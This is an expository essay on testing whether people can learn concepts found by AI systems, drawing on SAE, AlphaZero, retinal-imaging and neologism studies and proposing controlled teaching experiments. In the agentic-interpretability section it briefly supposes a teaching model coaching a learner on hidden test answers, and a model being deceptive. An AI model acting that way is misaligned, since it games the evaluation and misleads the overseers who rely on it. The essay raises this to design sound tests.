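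*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses results like these to defend SAEs against recent criticism. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, classifiers that used SAE features to detect a given concept did no better than classifiers that used the language model's activity directly. The paper argues that SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know which concept to look for. Once a feature has a name, researchers can mark which texts contain the concept and test it without the SAE, so an unreliable feature can still lead to a sound hypothesis.

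This is a good answer to the earlier findings that SAE features often change between training runs and that features of partly random SAEs are almost as easy to describe. Even if the language model doesn't use a feature, the described concept may still predict clicks. With thousands of features, some will correlate with clicks by chance, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines large-scale hypothesis generation with large-scale testing.

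*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for known circumstances when they select the features. In a medical study, the hospital would be an obvious one to include, since otherwise many of the selected features might only describe how each hospital writes its notes.

However, Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if the concept is a familiar one, such as surprise. Their method selects for concepts that a language model can put into words, so it helps little with a cluster that nobody can describe.

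### When every description fails

One failed description means little, because descriptions of the same feature can vary a lot. The evaluators should collect several from pathologists and language models. They should also look at the images that the best description misplaces, since these may suggest a better wording.

If ten useless descriptions each get a separate test on 40 images, the best will typically score about 62% by luck. So when the best of ten descriptions scores 60%, that is no evidence that any of them works, and even a score of 70% needs confirming on new images.

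As with the pair judgements, types X and Y can serve as a control. If readers using the descriptions sort 85% of images correctly into X and Y but only 55% into A and B, the difficulty comes from the clusters.

When there are many clusters, evaluators should report how many could not be described and who wrote the descriptions. For a set like the 47 mesothelioma clusters, they might write that "for 12 of the 47 clusters, none of ten descriptions let readers sort new tiles better than chance". Leaving out the 12 would make the method look more interpretable than it is, and might discard the clusters that pathologists know least about.

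Counting the 12 as noise would also be a mistake. The groups in the earlier example with 100 weak cues are real, but no short description could capture them. A reader who perfectly applied a description naming five of the cues would place only 63% of items correctly. Conversely, the two halves of an evenly spread line are easy to describe, although the line contains no groups. The tests of recurrence and outcomes are the way to check whether a cluster is noise, and A and B passed them. Pathologists may also be able to learn the difference from examples even if nobody can put it into words.

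## Teach the clusters to people and measure what they learn

To find out whether pathologists can learn to tell A from B by looking at examples, the evaluators could run a teaching experiment:

1. Divide the pathologists at random into two groups, and have everyone sort 40 images without feedback.
2. Train the first group on 40 other images. For each one, the pathologist guesses A or B and then sees the correct label.
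3. Train the second group, the controls, on the same images, but with the labels shuffled so that there is nothing to learn.
4. Have everyone sort 40 new images without feedback, and compare how much the two groups improved.

Everyone should see a few labelled examples before the first test, since the names A and B mean nothing to a newcomer. Control groups are necessary because people may improve only because they get used to the task or because the last set of images is easier. If the evaluators were teaching people to solve problems instead of sorting images, the control groups could train on randomly chosen problems with correct answers.

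As in the test of descriptions, each set of 40 should contain ten images from each cluster at each hospital. That takes at least 30 images for each combination of cluster and hospital. Hospital 1 supplied only 20 B images and Hospital 2 only 20 A images, so the evaluators would also need images from new patients and would assign each image to the nearest cluster centre.

Suppose each group has 12 pathologists. The first group improves from 52% to 68%, and the controls improve from 51% to 53%. The first group gains 14 points more than the controls, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it has very probably learned something. With four pathologists in each group, the standard error would be almost 8 points, and the same result could be luck.

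### Searching AlphaZero for concepts

AlphaZero is a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people had not, then tried to teach those concepts to grandmasters.

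AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal activity, much like a feature of an SAE. To find one, they took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. They then solved

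$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+\ \ge\ v^\top z_t^-\ \text{ for every step } t$$

where $z_t^+$ is the network's activity $t$ steps into the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ is its activity at the same step of the worse one. The solution is a direction that the preferred continuation has more of at every step. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$ keeps most entries of $v$ at zero. (Taken literally, a vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition, so the comparison also has to require some minimum gap.) If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

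The team did not specify which concepts the method should look for. To favour advanced ones, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and directions that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

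The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The team collected positions that fitted the concept and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

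As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's positions, but they also improved less on other random positions. So the positions chosen for a concept were better lessons in general, and some of their benefit had little to do with that concept.

The second filter tested novelty. The team approximated each $v$ twice, once using the main directions of the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and once using those on grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 175 of every 10,000 original candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some player may still have thought of it. Schut and colleagues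 accept that a new chess concept will often be closely related to known ones.

### Four grandmasters

The four people in the trial were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

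In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a slow queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what exactly the two puzzles have in common. Even so, this grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before training and two of four afterwards.

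All four grandmasters improved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The paper lists the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16, or 44%.)

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, and the total gain was 11 puzzles. If each concept counts once, no set of whole-number gains that fits these facts has a standard error below about 0.3. The improvement is still probably real, but it is less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven.

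People may still be able to learn the five concepts for which scores didn't rise. If training doubled a grandmaster's chance of solving any puzzle, from 25% to 50%, the score on four puzzles after training would still be no higher than the score on four puzzles before it about 34% of the time. Scores didn't rise for five of the 13 concepts, or 38%, so the results are consistent with all 13 being equally learnable. Each grandmaster also had a different set of concepts, so when one of them failed to learn a concept, nobody else had tried it, and the cause could have been the concept, the person or the choice of puzzles.

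An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible standard because AlphaZero is stronger than any grandmaster, but it counts equally good moves as wrong. It also measures whether the grandmasters began to play more like AlphaZero in these positions, which isn't quite the same as playing better.

The lack of a human control group is a more serious problem, because a grandmaster who has seen a dozen strange solutions might start looking for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but the student networks also got better at positions unrelated to the concept they had studied, so the grandmasters may also have benefited in a general way. Researchers could check by teaching each grandmaster half of the concepts and testing every concept. If scores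 rose equally for the concepts they had not studied, the training would have taught a general habit.

Based on the study, we think people can probably learn something from AlphaZero's examples without a description, but the study doesn't show which concepts, if any, the participants learned.

### Do chess networks use human concepts?

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, although it was trained without human games.

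In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied how this changes with depth in an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained simple classifiers to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre and secure advanced squares for knights, from the network's activity. In the early layers, the best classifiers were up to about 85% accurate. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50–65%, where guessing would give about 50%.

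Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move, have drifted towards "alien" representations. Their results fit that conclusion but may have a simpler explanation. An early layer still holds most of the information about where the pieces are, so a classifier can work out whether a knight has a secure square even if the network never uses that idea. A late layer needs only the information that matters for choosing the move and may have discarded the rest, so it could lose a human concept without gaining a non-human one.

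They also tested the classifiers on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of classifier. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the classifiers had learned from ordinary chess too, so the drop could reflect the classifiers' own failure to generalise.

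Schut and colleagues searched late layers of AlphaZero because its own games produced more independent directions of activity there than grandmasters' games did (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer). Both studies suggest that late layers are a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, but only teaching or testing can show whether a particular direction is useful.

### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

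A chess expert can follow AlphaZero's moves and see that they work. The tissue images are more like photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists don't normally try to tell a patient's sex from these photographs, but networks can do it very well. The best network, trained on about 1.8 million photographs, has an AUC of 0.97.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) showed in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that clinicians could build such a model without writing code. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model was 86.5% accurate on photographs from the original source and 78.6% accurate on photographs from elsewhere. On the photographs from elsewhere, it was 85.4% accurate for healthy eyes but 69.4% accurate for eyes with disease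 of the fovea, the area of sharpest vision. Korot and colleagues inferred that the fovea is important to the model's predictions, which narrows down where the cue might be without identifying it.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for cues they could teach. They trained a network on a much smaller collection, and it reached an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital. They then made heat maps of the areas that influenced the network most, and altered photographs so that it would score them as more male or more female. The blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, seemed more prominent in the "male" versions. They turned these impressions into 14 specific hypotheses.

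They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine passed. They tested those nine on another 400, and five passed. The blood vessels in male eyes had a greater total length, with more branches and more junctions. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The second test was worth doing. Men and women differed in the number of vessel branches by 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs, but by only 0.27 in the next 400. When researchers choose hypotheses because they fit a small sample well, the effects usually shrink in a larger one.

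Delavari and colleagues then taught the cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and picked the male one. The training took about 15 minutes. It consisted of a short presentation of the cues with illustrations, then 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, participants did another 100 pairs without feedback:

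| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Neither group did significantly better than chance before training, and the ophthalmologists' years of looking at retinas gave them no advantage after it. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research by Biederman and Shiffrar on telling the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that professionals take years to master. Once the researchers had pointed out a simple distinguishing feature, novices quickly did as well as the professionals, so finding the cue may be harder than learning to use it.

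AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so it can be compared directly with these scores. The participants scored 66%, which is below the 73% of the network that inspired the cues and about a third of the way from guessing to the best network's 97%, although the photographs differed.

This study had no control group either, but we find it hard to believe that practice alone would raise scores by 14 points in a task that people had been doing at chance level. We are less sure what they learned. If the five verified cues were independent, someone who measured them perfectly and combined them ideally would get about 65% of pairs right. The cues overlap, since eyes with more branches also tend to have more junctions, so the true figure is probably lower. The participants did at least as well by eye. They may have learned something extra from the practice pairs, or the test pairs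 may have been easier than average. Training one group on the descriptions alone and another on the examples alone would help to separate these explanations.

People can also learn a real cue that differs from the one the network uses. Delavari and colleagues showed that male and female eyes differ in five ways, but they did not show that their network relied on those differences. The same team notes in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) that heat maps show which areas matter to a network but not which features it uses there.

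Other searches have found other cues. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which known measurements, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of about 0.78. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used artificial images that exaggerated what a network responded to. More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, made an eye look more male to the network. Previous research had suggested the opposite, and the experts who reviewed the images thought that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in the data might be responsible. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* described the features behind these predictions as still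 elusive.

### Predicting what the machine will do

A teaching test for clusters measures whether people can predict if the algorithm will assign a new image to A or B, because the algorithm's own assignments are the only labels to check their answers against. By contrast, when people learn to tell a patient's sex from retinal photographs, their answers can be checked against the patient's recorded sex.

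Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) discuss this kind of test in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which a language model actively teaches a person how it works and adapts its explanations to what the person seems to know. The measure of success is the person's understanding. Evaluators can test this by asking the person to predict the model's behaviour in new cases, and an explanation that doesn't improve those predictions has failed even if it feels clear and satisfying.

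Each learner's questions shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one. Kim and colleagues recognise that this makes the method hard to evaluate. It would help to fix the test cases before the conversation starts and hide them from the teaching model, which might otherwise coach the learner on the answers. Kim and colleagues also say the approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive, because it depends on the model's cooperation.

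People can also do well on prediction tests by using what they already knew. Pathologist 1's types match the clusters on 120 of the 200 images, so a pathologist who learned nothing except "call X images A" would predict 60% of the clusters correctly. To prevent this, the evaluators could take half of the test images from the 120 matches and half from the 80 mismatches. Using only that rule would then give 50% accuracy, and anyone who did clearly better must have learned something else about the clusters.

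### New words that a model can explain

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a language model a new word and then asked it what the word meant. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The team added a list for the new word and adjusted only those numbers, using example responses that shared a property, such as flattery, brevity or wrong answers. Afterwards, using the word in a request made the model produce responses with that property.

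When the team asked the model to describe the word, it often gave a sensible definition. They tested each definition by putting it into a request in place of the word and checking whether the responses still had the property. This is similar to having a new reader sort images from a description, except that a model uses the description instead of a person.

Some of the descriptions that passed were "machine-only synonyms", words that affect the model in the right way but seem unrelated to a human reader. For example, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for very short answers. Asking for a "lack" answer did produce shorter ones, though few people would guess that meaning.

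Even if one language model can use another's description of cluster A, people may not be able to, so the evaluators would still have to test the description on pathologists.

### When people fail to learn

Suppose the 12 trained pathologists average 51% on the final test. With 480 answers in total, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the result rules out an average much above 56%. With only one pathologist and 40 images, the margin would be about 15 points, so a score of 51% would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to 66%.

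Even when a test shows precisely how little the pathologists learned, there are several possible reasons. They may have seen too few examples, be unable to see the cue, or see many weak cues but be unable to combine them. Training a simple classifier on the same examples, using the algorithm's own measurements, can help distinguish these reasons. Schut and colleagues used a student network in a similar way.

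In the earlier example with 100 weak cues, suppose a classifier estimates each cue's average in each cluster from 20 labelled items, ten per cluster, and assigns new items to the cluster with the nearer averages. It will get roughly 80% right, compared with 93% with the true averages, so the 20 examples contain plenty of information. A person who learned from the same examples but could use only five of the cues would get about 57%, and would need around 200 test items to show that this wasn't luck.

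If the classifier also fails, the evaluators should provide more examples before concluding that the pathologists can't learn the difference. If the classifier succeeds and the pathologists don't, the evaluators can try making the difference easier to see, for instance by showing the most typical images first, placing A and B images side by side or exaggerating fine texture. As a control, they should use the same method to teach the pathologists a subtle difference that other people have learned.

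The evaluators could then reasonably report that pathologists with this much training could not learn to recognise A and B. Longer training might still work, since professional chick sexers practise for years. The failure wouldn't invalidate the recurrence results, but pathologists would be unable to check the algorithm's assignments by eye. A hospital that used the clusters would therefore need other checks, such as processing some tumours twice and continuing to track recurrences.
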